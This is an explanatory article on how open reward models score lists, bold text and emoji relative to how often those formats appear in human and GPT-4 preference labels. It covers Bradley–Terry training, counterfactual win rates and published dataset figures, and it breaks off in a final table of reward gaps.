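# How strongly reward models favour lists, bold text and emoji compared with how often these appear in preference labels

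## What does a reward model learn from, and how is its taste for a format measured?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, that estimates how good people would judge the response to be. Companies that build language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that teaches a model already able to answer questions to give answers people like. People can't rate every response the language model produces during that training, so they rate a sample. The reward model learns to predict their judgements, and its scores are then used in place of human ratings.

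Those scores depend partly on format, which here means lists, bold text and emoji, all of which an editor could remove without changing what the words say. Researchers have found that open reward models often score a text higher when it contains one of these, even if few of the preferred responses in the training data do. Whether that counts as a distortion depends on what the labellers favoured. Comparing the models' scores with the labellers' choices takes some care, because the same data give very different numbers depending on what one counts.

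### From a judgement to a training example

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled as preferred (chosen) and the other as rejected. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) prints two answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise.

| Version | Response |
|---|---|
| Sentence | Exercise benefits include better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood. |
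| List | The benefits of exercise are: 1) Better heart health, 2) Stronger bones, 3) Mood elevation. |

If a labeller picks the list, the list becomes the chosen response and the sentence the rejected one. The pair doesn't show why. The labeller may have liked the numbering, preferred "mood elevation" to "improved mood", or had no real preference and picked one anyway.

Some labels come from ordinary users. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analyses the LMSYS-Arena dataset, which holds about 55,000 conversations between users and more than 70 language models, together with the users' preferences. Other labels come from professional annotators, whom laboratories hire through data vendors. When annotators give graded ratings, developers usually reduce them to chosen and rejected, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so a 5 against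 a 2 is treated the same as a 5 against a 4. Meta used the size of the difference when training its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. A mild preference for bullet points therefore usually carries the same weight in the data as a firm objection to a false statement.

Language models also do the labelling, which costs far less than using people. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) prompts a language model with both responses and takes the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token. These two probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, are the label. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, GPT-4 graded four responses per prompt for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and responses with higher average grades count as preferred. Preference labels can therefore reflect people's preferences or GPT-4's, and many training sets mix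 the two.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the training loss

Most reward models rest on an assumption from a 1952 statistics paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. Each response has a reward, and the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

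Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% probability, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% probability. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so a reward of −3 is only meaningful when compared with another reward.

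To build the reward model, developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. They then adjust the parameters, written $\theta$, to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, $r_\theta$ the reward that the model computes with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over pairs. A pair with equal rewards contributes 0.69 to the loss. If the chosen response leads by 2 the contribution falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 it rises to 2.13.

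This formula does not separate content from format. Any feature of the text that helps predict the label can lower the loss, and formats are easy to pick up because they reach the model as literal characters. In Markdown, the markup that chat models write, bold text is a phrase between two pairs of asterisks. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measure bold by counting those asterisk pairs in the raw response. *SteerRM* (2026) describes an internal feature that activates on the same markers in texts as different as a property listing and a talk announcement.

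Once trained, the reward model scores responses from the policy, which is the language model that developers are training. An algorithm then shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model, which limits how far the policy shifts to gain reward. The policy is trained to maximise $\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty.

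### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Three measures describe the labels. Prevalence is the percentage of responses in a dataset that contain a format, and it can be computed separately for chosen and rejected responses. The prevalence gap is the percentage for chosen responses minus the percentage for rejected ones. The label win rate uses only discordant pairs, in which exactly one of the two responses has the format, and so excludes most of the data. It is the share of these pairs in which labellers chose the response with the format.

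The counterfactual win rate measures a trained reward model's preference for a format. It is calculated from counterfactual pairs, each made up of two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that format. The rate is the share of pairs in which the model gives the formatted version the higher reward, with ties counted as half.

In an invented dataset of 1,000 preference pairs, 30 pairs have bold text only in the chosen response, 10 only in the rejected response, 10 in both and 950 in neither. Bold therefore appears in 40 chosen responses and 20 rejected ones. A trained reward model then scores each of these 60 responses with and without the bold. If the bold version scores higher 53 times, ties twice and scores lower 5 times, its win rate is (53 + 1) / 60, or 90%, counting each tie as half a win.

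| Invented data, 1,000 pairs | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen response has it | 30 | 130 |
| Only the rejected response has it | 10 | 110 |
| Both have it | 10 | 200 |
| Neither has it | 950 | 560 |
| Prevalence in chosen responses | 4% | 33% |
| Prevalence in rejected responses | 2% | 31% |
| Prevalence gap | 2 points | 2 points |
| Label win rate | 75% (30 of 40) | 54% (130 of 240) |
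| Counterfactual win rate | 90% (54 of 60) | 60% (384 of 640) |

Bold and lists have the same prevalence gap, but labellers treated them quite differently. When only one of two responses used bold, labellers chose it three times in four. When only one used a list, they were close to indifferent. A rare format can win most of the comparisons in which it appears and still have a small prevalence gap, because the gap is calculated over all 1,000 pairs and the label win rate over only the discordant ones.

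A reader also cannot calculate the label win rate from the two prevalences alone. Zhang and colleagues tabulate how many preferred and unpreferred responses carry each format, which gives the prevalences and the gap between them. But in the invented data, prevalences of 4% and 2% would fit any label win rate from 67% (no pair has bold on both sides) to 100% (every rejected response with bold is paired with a chosen one that also has it). Calculating the win rate requires counting pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for lists in a sample of 2,500 training pairs and found that the structured answer won 65.5% of the discordant ones.

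Estimates for rare formats are also less precise. With 40 discordant pairs, the 95% confidence interval around the 75% for bold is roughly 60% to 86%. With 240 pairs, the interval for lists is about 48% to 60%, which includes 50% and so does not rule out indifference.

Even a precise label win rate does not isolate the effect of format, because the response with bold text may also be longer or more accurate. Comparing a reward model's average scores for formatted and plain responses has the same problem. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that, for several leading reward models, comparing averages in this way gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a causal estimate did, and smaller effects of sentiment. This is why researchers are interested in counterfactual pairs.

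The counterfactual win rate records which answer scores higher, but not by how much. Shinoda and colleagues print an example in which the reward model FsfairX gives a formatted answer −3.0312 and a plain one −3.0468. The answers also differ in content, but the example shows how small a winning margin can be. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap of 0.0156 into a 50.4% preference, while a win count would count it as a full win. The scores are neighbouring multiples of 1/64, which suggests low-precision arithmetic, and at that precision exact ties will happen. Bharadwaj and colleagues give ties no credit, while Zhang and colleagues give them half. Zhang and colleagues also treat 50% as the mark of an unbiased model, which holds if the format is worth nothing to a reader, but some formatting is useful, such as numbered steps in a recipe. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore ask people to judge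 the same counterfactual pairs and compare the model with them, which seems the better standard, although it costs more.

### How researchers build counterfactual pairs

The simplest method is to delete the format from a response. Zhang and colleagues took prompts from LMSYS-Arena, generated responses with seven open models, and removed a given format from responses that contained it, which gave 200 pairs for each format. This is close to ideal for bold text because deleting the asterisks leaves every word in place, although a heading that loses its bold becomes a stray fragment on its own line. Deletion works less well for lists. Without its numerals, the exercise example reads "The benefits of exercise are: Better heart health, Stronger bones, Mood elevation", with capitals in mid-sentence. If a reward model gives this a lower score, the reason may be the clumsy prose and not the missing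 list. Deleting an emoji can also remove meaning.

Deleting a format also measures its effect only on responses that already had it. Reber and colleagues distinguish an attribute's average effect on texts that have it from its average effect on texts that lack it, and they see no reason to expect the two to match. For example, a reward model may score a long technical answer only slightly lower without bold, but score a one-line reply much higher with it.

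Having a language model rewrite the response avoids the clumsy prose and works in both directions. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, varies style this way. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a language model turns each detailed Markdown response into a detailed plain-text version and a short one. However, language models also make changes they weren't asked for. GPT-4o corrects spelling and adjusts tone even when told to change only one attribute, and these edits also affect the reward.

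RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, deals with this by rewriting twice. Start from a response $y$ that has the format. A language model rewrites it without the format, then rewrites that rewrite to put the format back. The researcher discards the original and compares the two rewrites:

$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

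$R$ is the reward, and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ and $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ are rewrites of $y$ without and with the format. For a response that starts out plain, the procedure is reversed. Both texts in the comparison have now passed through the rewriter, so any unintended changes it tends to make should affect both and cancel on average.

Reber and colleagues tested this on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review, with 30% of its words misspelled, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. When it was rewritten again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the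 two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the share of typos grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The proof that RATE is unbiased needs two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must follow the same distribution in both rewriting directions, and their effect on the reward must add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. Typo correction fits the first assumption well. Formats fit it less well because turning prose into a list tends to cut connecting words and the reverse tends to add them, so these side effects may not cancel. Reber and colleagues applied the method to sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness, not to lists or bold text.

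Bharadwaj and colleagues did use it for lists, with GPT-4o as the rewriter, but their prompts call for some caution. The first instruction asks for a "more structured" answer, which could add headings or reorder the points as well as add a list. The second is supposed to remove that structure, but in their appendix it is a word-for-word copy of the instruction for removing flattery. This may be a mistake in the appendix only. If GPT-4o did receive the instruction as printed, it was not told to remove the list, and some of the supposedly plain versions may still have one.

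## How common are lists, bold text and emoji in preferred responses?

In the four datasets below, emoji appear in only 0.5% to 2% of preferred responses, while lists appear in 15% to 62%. Bold text varies most in relative terms, from about 2% in a widely used training set to 43% in a benchmark that GPT-4 judges. The question of whether reward models favour rare formats therefore applies mainly to emoji and, in some datasets, bold text.

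The four counts come from the version of Zhang and colleagues' paper published in 2025. RLHFlow-Preference-700K combines at least eight open datasets, including UltraFeedback, and developers have trained several strong open reward models on it. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, 258 language models answered the same 805 prompts, and GPT-4 compared each answer with its own.

| Dataset | Labeller | Pairs | Lists, chosen / rejected | Bold, chosen / rejected | Emoji, chosen / rejected |
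|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference-700K | Mixed | 700,000 | 14.99% / 10.77% | 2.40% / 1.74% | 0.49% / 0.61% |
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 49,865 | 38.84% / 31.67% | 7.61% / 4.54% | 0.73% / 0.62% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 169,927 | 61.73% / 49.96% | 42.76% / 16.78% | 1.99% / 1.40% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,135 | 34.52% / 27.88% | 3.15% / 2.62% | 1.08% / 1.00% |

Only 2.40% of the chosen responses in RLHFlow-Preference-700K contain bold text, but that is 16,800 responses, compared with about 12,200 rejected ones. Emoji appear in about 3,400 chosen responses and 4,300 rejected ones.

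As in the invented dataset, the two prevalences set a limit on the label win rate. The limit is the rate that would hold if no pair had the format on both sides:

$$w = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r}$$

where $p_c$ is the prevalence in chosen responses and $p_r$ the prevalence in rejected ones. Any pairs with the format on both sides would push the true rate further from 50%, so the formula gives the lowest possible win rate when the format is more common in chosen responses, and the highest possible one when it is more common in rejected responses. (For lists in AlpacaEval the two prevalences add up to more than 100%, so some pairs must have lists on both sides, and the limit below allows for that.)

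| Dataset | Lists | Bold | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference-700K | 58% or more | 58% or more | 45% or less |
| LMSYS-Arena | 55% or more | 63% or more | 54% or more |
| AlpacaEval | 57% or more | 72% or more | 59% or more |
| UltraFeedback | 55% or more | 55% or more | 52% or more |

In RLHFlow-Preference-700K, the prevalence gap is 4.2 points for lists and only 0.7 points for bold, yet the lower limit is 58% for both. Chosen responses are longer than rejected ones in all four datasets (for example, 192 words against 160 in LMSYS-Arena), and longer answers have more room for lists and bold headings. Some of the preference for formatting may therefore be a preference for length.

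### Do people dislike emoji?

Two versions of Zhang and colleagues' paper give different emoji figures for LMSYS-Arena. In the 2024 preprint, emoji appear in 0.073% of chosen responses and 0.616% of rejected ones, which would mean that people strongly disliked them. The published table has 0.73% and 0.62%, which makes emoji slightly more common in chosen responses. The Arena figures for length, lists and bold text are identical in both versions, so the 0.073% is almost certainly a misplaced decimal point.

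The published paper still contains the claim that GPT-4 prefers emoji and hyperlinks but people do not. That fits the preprint's figure but not the corrected one. About 364 chosen and 309 rejected Arena responses contain emoji, a difference only slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Hyperlinks are also more common in chosen responses (1.20%) than in rejected ones (1.08%).

The evidence that GPT-4 favours emoji is also mixed. Emoji are clearly more common in preferred responses in AlpacaEval, but in UltraFeedback the difference is so small that it could be chance, and it disappears in the preprint's larger sample of UltraFeedback pairs (1.045% against 1.048%). In a more direct test, however, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo counterfactual pairs, and it preferred the version with emoji 86.75% of the time. They report no such test with people. The clearest sign of a dislike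 is in RLHFlow-Preference-700K, where emoji are more common in rejected responses by more than chance would explain. But that dataset mixes several kinds of labeller, so the dislike can't be attributed to people in particular.

### People and GPT-4 on the same pairs

People and GPT-4 both favour lists and bold text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preference is typically stronger, and their most striking evidence is the figures for bold in AlpacaEval. But AlpacaEval is a poor dataset for comparing labellers, because if the better models among the 258 also use more bold, bold will be common in winning answers even if GPT-4 had no preference for it. The shares also depend on which comparisons are included. The preprint includes 207,687 of the 207,690 possible comparisons, with bold in 32.13% of chosen and 9.27% of rejected responses. The published version includes about 38,000 fewer,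 and both shares are 8 to 11 percentage points higher.

A fair comparison needs people and GPT-4 to label the same pairs. They did so for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo each gave a preference. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed these labels with a toolkit that measures which traits go with being preferred. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair and marks which response has more of a trait, such as bold and italic text. The toolkit then compares the marks with the preference labels and computes

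$$\text{strength} = q\,(2w - 1)$$

where $q$ is the share of pairs that differ in the trait and $w$ is the label win rate among those pairs. A strength of zero can therefore mean either that labellers were indifferent or that the trait hardly ever occurred.

For bold and italics, the strength is 0.15 to 0.16 with expert labels, 0.16 to 0.17 with non-expert labels and 0.21 with GPT-4 Turbo labels. Since 31% of the pairs differ in this trait, these values mean that the labels favour the response with more bold and italics in roughly 75%, 77% and 84% of those pairs. For structured formatting, a broader trait, the same calculation gives about 74%, 77% and 81%. GPT-4 Turbo favours formatting more than people do, but by less than 10 percentage points. Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI labellers may follow simpler rules of thumb than people, and non-experts simpler ones than experts.

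### Separate grades in UltraFeedback

Zhang and colleagues describe the format biases in UltraFeedback as less pronounced and suggest this may be because its labels depend on the average of four grades from GPT-4 rather than a single verdict. If bold text raises an answer's helpfulness grade by one point and leaves the other three unchanged, the average rises by only a quarter of a point, whereas a single overall verdict has no averaging to dilute the effect.

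This explanation fits the figures for bold, which has a smaller gap in UltraFeedback than in any of the other three datasets, but not the figures for lists. The list gap in UltraFeedback is 6.6 points, close to the 7.2 points in LMSYS-Arena and larger than the 4.2 points in RLHFlow-Preference-700K. The preprint used 340,025 UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 61,135 in the published version, and reports a list gap of 10.9 points for UltraFeedback, larger than the one in LMSYS-Arena. One possible reason is that some prompts ask for a list, and a response that includes one should then get a higher grade for instruction-following.

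The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the grading method. A proper test would have GPT-4 label the same pairs twice, once with separate grades and once with a single verdict.

### Lists in the Skywork data

Bharadwaj and colleagues found a label win rate of 65.5% for lists in the Skywork collection, which is used to train many leading open reward models. The collection combines several preference datasets, including HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and WildGuard. GPT-4o marked which responses in the sample were lists. A response with technical jargon beat one without it only 54.4% of the time, so lists predicted the label much better than jargon did.

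The 65.5% estimate for lists is fairly precise even on cautious assumptions. If only one pair in ten had a list in just one of its two responses, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to 71%, well above the 50% that would indicate no preference. GPT-4o also recorded whether each question asked for a list, explicitly or by implication, but the 65.5% combines questions that did with questions that didn't, so some of the preference may be for answers that did what the user wanted.

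OffsetBias is a dataset designed to counteract biases in models that judge text, so its labels are not an ordinary sample of opinion, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human preferences. The 65.5% is best read as a description of what the Skywork reward models learned from. It does not show whether the models exaggerated the preference in that data.

### Bold text is no longer rare in Arena data

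The figures for bold are low partly because the data is old. Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 English conversations that Chatbot Arena, the site behind LMSYS-Arena, collected between June and August 2024. They also analysed PRISM, a set of about 8,000 conversations on controversial and value-laden topics. The table gives the share of pairs in which one response has more of the format and, after the semicolon, the label win rate calculated from their figures.

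| Format | Arena, mid-2024 | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered lists | 48%; 58.0% | 30%; 69.5% | 16%; 73.0% |
| Bold and italics | 60%; 56.5% | 31%; 76.5% | 2%; 67.5% |
| Emoji | 2%; 54.0% | 1%; 55.0% | 1%; 39.0% |

These shares include pairs in which both responses use bold and one uses more of it, so they don't measure how common bold is. They can still be compared with the older data. In LMSYS-Arena, bold appears in 7.61% of chosen and 4.54% of rejected responses, so at most about 12% of pairs contain any. In the 2024 sample, at least 60% of pairs contain some bold or italics, so at least 30% of all responses do. Including italics could hardly explain a difference that large. Bold is still scarce in PRISM, so its frequency also depends on the subject and on which models wrote the responses.

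The advantage of using bold seems to have shrunk as bold became more common in Arena data. Its label win rate was at least 63% in the older release and is 56.5% in the newer one. Part of the drop may come from the change of measure, since having some bold where the other response has none is a bigger difference than having a little more. Bold may also have once distinguished the stronger models, then stopped doing so when most models adopted it.

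Emoji remained rare. About 200 Arena pairs (2%) differ in emoji, too few to distinguish 54% from indifference. The 39% in PRISM is based on about 80 pairs and suggests at most a mild dislike of emoji.

Because a language model marked the traits, these numbers have more error than a count of asterisks would. In another experiment, Findeis and colleagues compared responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The strength for bold and italics was −0.42 when Gemini marked the responses and −0.18 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Both marked Claude 3.7 Sonnet as using less bold and italics than GPT-4o, but they disagreed considerably about how often it did.

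### Formatting at equal length

Formatted answers tend to be longer, and several of the datasets show a strong preference for length. Findeis and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena has introduced a correction for Markdown style in its rankings. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) separate the influence of formatting from that of length in the preference data itself, without deciding in advance which features to look for.

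The method turns each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks these differences into simpler parts, then learns 32 features, of which about four are active in any one pair. A language model writes a description of each feature based on the pairs where that feature is most active. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes the predicted win rate, holding the difference in word count constant.

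One of these features in the Arena data is Markdown formatting, which covers headings, lists and bold. It occurs in 45% of the data and raises the predicted win rate by 19 points. That is the difference between pairs where only the other response has the feature and pairs where only this one does, so it corresponds to a label win rate of about 60%. In the Arena sample of Findeis and colleagues, structured formatting has a win rate of 62%, with no adjustment for length. The samples and traits are not identical, and Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. But the two win rates are close, which suggests that length explains little of Arena users' preference for formatting.

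The study provides less evidence on emoji because none of its estimates isolate them. Its opening diagram shows a 15% higher win rate with emoji, but this is an example of the kind of result the method can produce and isn't tied to a particular dataset. In the comparison across datasets, emoji are part of a broader feature for an informal, expressive tone, which also includes jokes and exclamations. Arena users strongly prefer that tone and PRISM's annotators dislike it, so the other elements may make emoji seem more or less popular than they are.

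The strongest preference for lists is in Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators choose among four responses that one model wrote to reflect different values. A response in paragraphs has a predicted win rate 48 points lower than one with bullet points, which means the bullet points would win about 74% of the time. Annotators also explained their choices, and one chose a cycling tour itinerary because "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned".

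Many annotators in Community Alignment labelled enough conversations for Movva and colleagues to estimate their individual preferences. These annotators disagreed more about paragraphs versus lists than about any other feature, with about 18% preferring paragraphs. The preference also varied with age, education and gender. A reward model that gives a response the same score for every reader cannot represent the minority's preference.

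## How consistently do reward models score the formatted version higher?

Most preference models score a response higher when it has bold text or a list, but they differ sharply on emoji. In the widest comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on the counterfactual pairs described earlier, with 200 pairs for each format. FsfairX, a reward model whose training data are known, scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs and the emoji version higher in 15%. These rates measure how consistently a model favours a format. Researchers have published far fewer figures on how much reward each format adds.

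### Seven models on the same pairs

The seven models produce preferences in different ways. FsfairX and OffsetBias-RM are Bradley–Terry reward models, which score each response separately. ArmoRM also scores responses separately, but it predicts several quality ratings and combines them into one reward. Zephyr is a chat model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its reward for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under Zephyr to its probability under the same model before DPO.

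The other three take both responses as input and compare them. Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B is built for such comparisons, Skywork-Critic writes a verdict, and GPT-4 Turbo acts as a judge.

Each cell below gives the counterfactual win rate, then the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the formatted version.

| Model | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5% (95.5 / 0 / 4.5) | 68.5% (68.5 / 0 / 31.5) | 15% (15 / 0 / 85) |
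| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% (77.5 / 0 / 22.5) | 84% (84 / 0 / 16) | 28% (28 / 0 / 72) |
| ArmoRM | 98% (98 / 0 / 2) | 50.5% (50.5 / 0 / 49.5) | 55% (55 / 0 / 45) |
| Zephyr | 37.5% (37.5 / 0 / 62.5) | 50% (82 / 0 / 18) | 26.5% (26.5 / 0 / 73.5) |
| Pairwise-model | 97% (95.5 / 3 / 1.5) | 93.5% (91 / 5 / 4) | 70.5% (48.5 / 44 / 7.5) |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% (98.5 / 0.5 / 1) | 88.75% (82 / 13.5 / 4.5) | 97.25% (95.5 / 3.5 / 1) |
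| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% (80 / 19 / 1) | 75.75% (44.5 / 53 / 2.5) | 86.75% (73.5 / 26.5 / 0) |

The paper gives the win rates in one table and the breakdowns in another, and the two tables differ in three cells. With ties counted as half, the breakdowns give 98.75% for Skywork-Critic on bold and 71% for GPT-4 Turbo on lists, both close to the listed win rates. The third difference is much larger, with Zephyr's win rate for lists at 50% in one table and 82% in the other. The paper's discussion describes Zephyr as having no bias towards lists, which fits 50%. The 82% may be a copying error, since it matches the figure for Skywork-Critic in the row directly above, but the paper doesn't make clear which figure is correct.

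Counting a tie as half a win can make models that behave very differently look alike. On lists, GPT-4 Turbo's breakdown gives a win rate of 71%, close to FsfairX's 68.5%. GPT-4 Turbo chose the list in 89 of the 200 pairs and the plain version in only 5, with 106 ties. FsfairX scored the list higher in 137 pairs and the plain version higher in 63. All the ties come from the three models that compare responses directly. A model that gives each response a score will almost always put one slightly ahead, even if the format barely affects its scores.

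With 200 pairs, the sampling error is small enough for most of these results to stand. The 95% margin around a win rate $w$, when there are no ties, is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{200}}$$

which is 6.9 percentage points at 50%. A model with no preference would therefore usually score between 43% and 57%. ArmoRM's results for lists and emoji fall in that range, as does Zephyr's for lists if the 50% is right. Every other result in the table is too far from 50% to be chance. The true margins may be somewhat wider, because several models answered each prompt and some pairs may share one.

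### FsfairX and its training data

FsfairX is the most informative of the seven because the prevalence of each format is known for its training data, RLHFlow-Preference-700K. Zhang and colleagues also tested exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". The third column is the limit on the label win rate, calculated from the two prevalences as before.

| Feature | Chosen / rejected | Label win rate | FsfairX win rate (95% interval) |
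|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.40% / 1.74% | 58% or more | 95.5% (92–98%) |
| Lists | 14.99% / 10.77% | 58% or more | 68.5% (62–75%) |
| Links | 2.15% / 1.89% | 53% or more | 64.5% (58–71%) |
| Affirmative openings | 5.58% / 5.19% | 52% or more | 59.5% (53–66%) |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% / 15.93% | 49% or less | 28.5% (23–35%) |
| Emoji | 0.49% / 0.61% | 45% or less | 15% (11–21%) |

A feature's frequency in the chosen responses is a poor predictor of how FsfairX scores it. Lists are six times as common as bold text in these responses, yet FsfairX favours bold text far more consistently. It penalises exclamation marks, although they are the most common of the six features.

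The balance between chosen and rejected responses is a much better guide to which features FsfairX favours. The model favours all four features that are more common in chosen responses and penalises both that are more common in rejected ones. Ranking the six features by their limits also gives the same order as ranking them by FsfairX's win rates, except that bold and lists, whose limits are almost equal, swap places.

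Emoji are the clearest case of a rare format with a large effect. They appear in about one response in 200, and their rates in chosen and rejected responses differ by only 0.12 percentage points. Yet FsfairX scored the version with emoji lower in 170 of 200 pairs. Measured by distance from the 50% that the paper expects of an unbiased model, its bias against emoji is nearly twice as large as its bias towards lists. The paper's discussion describes FsfairX as biased towards every feature except emoji and exclamation marks, which could suggest that it is neutral about those two.

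This pattern doesn't hold for every model. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, Zephyr's preferences mostly run opposite to those in its training data, UltraFeedback, although they consider the two consistent. Bold and emoji are slightly more common in UltraFeedback's chosen responses, but Zephyr penalises both. Exclamation marks are more common in the rejected responses (23.96% against 22.50%), but Zephyr favours them in 72% of pairs. Zephyr matches the data only on links and affirmative openings. One possible reason is that Zephyr's reward is a sum over all the tokens in a response, so deleting a few asterisks removes their terms and also changes the terms for the remaining tokens. The UltraFeedback gaps for bold and emoji are also very small, so a model has little to learn from.

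### Where the models disagree

Win rates for bold range from 37.5% (Zephyr) to 99.25% (Skywork-Critic), and win rates for emoji range from 15% (FsfairX) to 97.25% (Skywork-Critic). Zephyr is the only model that penalises bold, and no model clearly penalises lists.

The three models that favour emoji all process the two responses together. Of the four that score one response at a time, three penalise emoji and ArmoRM has no clear preference. Emoji may have more influence when a model processes both versions together, because they are the only difference between the two. But seven models are too few to test this, and they also differ in training data.

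FsfairX and Pairwise-model may be a closer comparison because they may share training data. Developers have trained both reward models and pairwise preference models on RLHFlow-Preference-700K, though Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether Pairwise-model is one of them. If it is, two models trained on the same labels have emoji win rates of 15% and 70.5%.

Reward models probably recognise formatting in similar ways, even when they score it differently. *SteerRM* found that the internal features that detect formatting transfer well from one reward model to another, and concluded that the early layers of different models represent formatting similarly. It attributes the remaining differences to how heavily each model relies on those features.

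Further training can change that reliance in unexpected directions. OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to counteract several biases, though not formatting specifically. After this training, the win rate for bold fell by 18 percentage points and the win rate for emoji rose by 13, which brought both closer to 50%. But the win rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### Consistency and size

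A win rate counts how often the bold version scores higher and ignores the margin, so a reward model that adds any fixed amount for bold, however small, has a win rate of 100%.

Suppose one reward model adds 0.05 points for bold text and another adds 2, and that both score a good answer 1 point higher than a mediocre one when neither answer has formatting.

| | Model that adds 0.05 | Model that adds 2 |
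|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual win rate for bold | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry preference for the bold version | 51% | 88% |
| Good plain answer minus mediocre bold answer | +0.95 | −1 |

The win rates are identical, but bold would only decide near-ties in the first model, while in the second it would put the mediocre answer above the good one. A model with a lower win rate can also have a larger average gap. For example, a model that adds 3 points for a list in 60% of responses and subtracts 0.1 in the rest has a win rate of 60% and an average gap of 1.76 points.

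In practice the effect of a format varies from one response to the next. If the reward gaps follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the win rate is

$$w = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The win rate therefore depends on the average gap relative to its own variation. For FsfairX, the average gap would be 1.7 standard deviations for bold, 0.5 for lists and −1.0 for emoji.

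The standard deviations are unknown. The one for lists is probably larger, because deleting a list damages the prose in some responses more than in others. If the standard deviation were 0.1 points for bold and 2 points for lists, FsfairX's win rates would correspond to average gaps of 0.17 for bold and 0.96 for lists. Lists would then add more than five times as much reward as bold, despite their much lower win rate.

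### Published reward gaps

The size of the effect can be measured by averaging the reward gap, but reward scales differ between models. In the examples Reber and colleagues print, ArmoRM's scores lie between about 0.04 and 0.17, so a gap of 0.05 would be large for ArmoRM and trivial for a model whose scores vary by several points. To correct for this, they divide each effect by the standard deviation of the rewards, though none of the effects they estimated concern formats.

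*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) gives the most complete figures for lists, bold text and emoji. It examines Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a Bradley–Terry model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Three language models from different companies each rewrote a response once with the format and once without it, and were told to change as little else as possible. The study used 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets and 64 prompts asking how to do an everyday task.

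| Format | Broad prompts | How-to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +0.39 ± 0.09 | +1.04 ± 0.17 |
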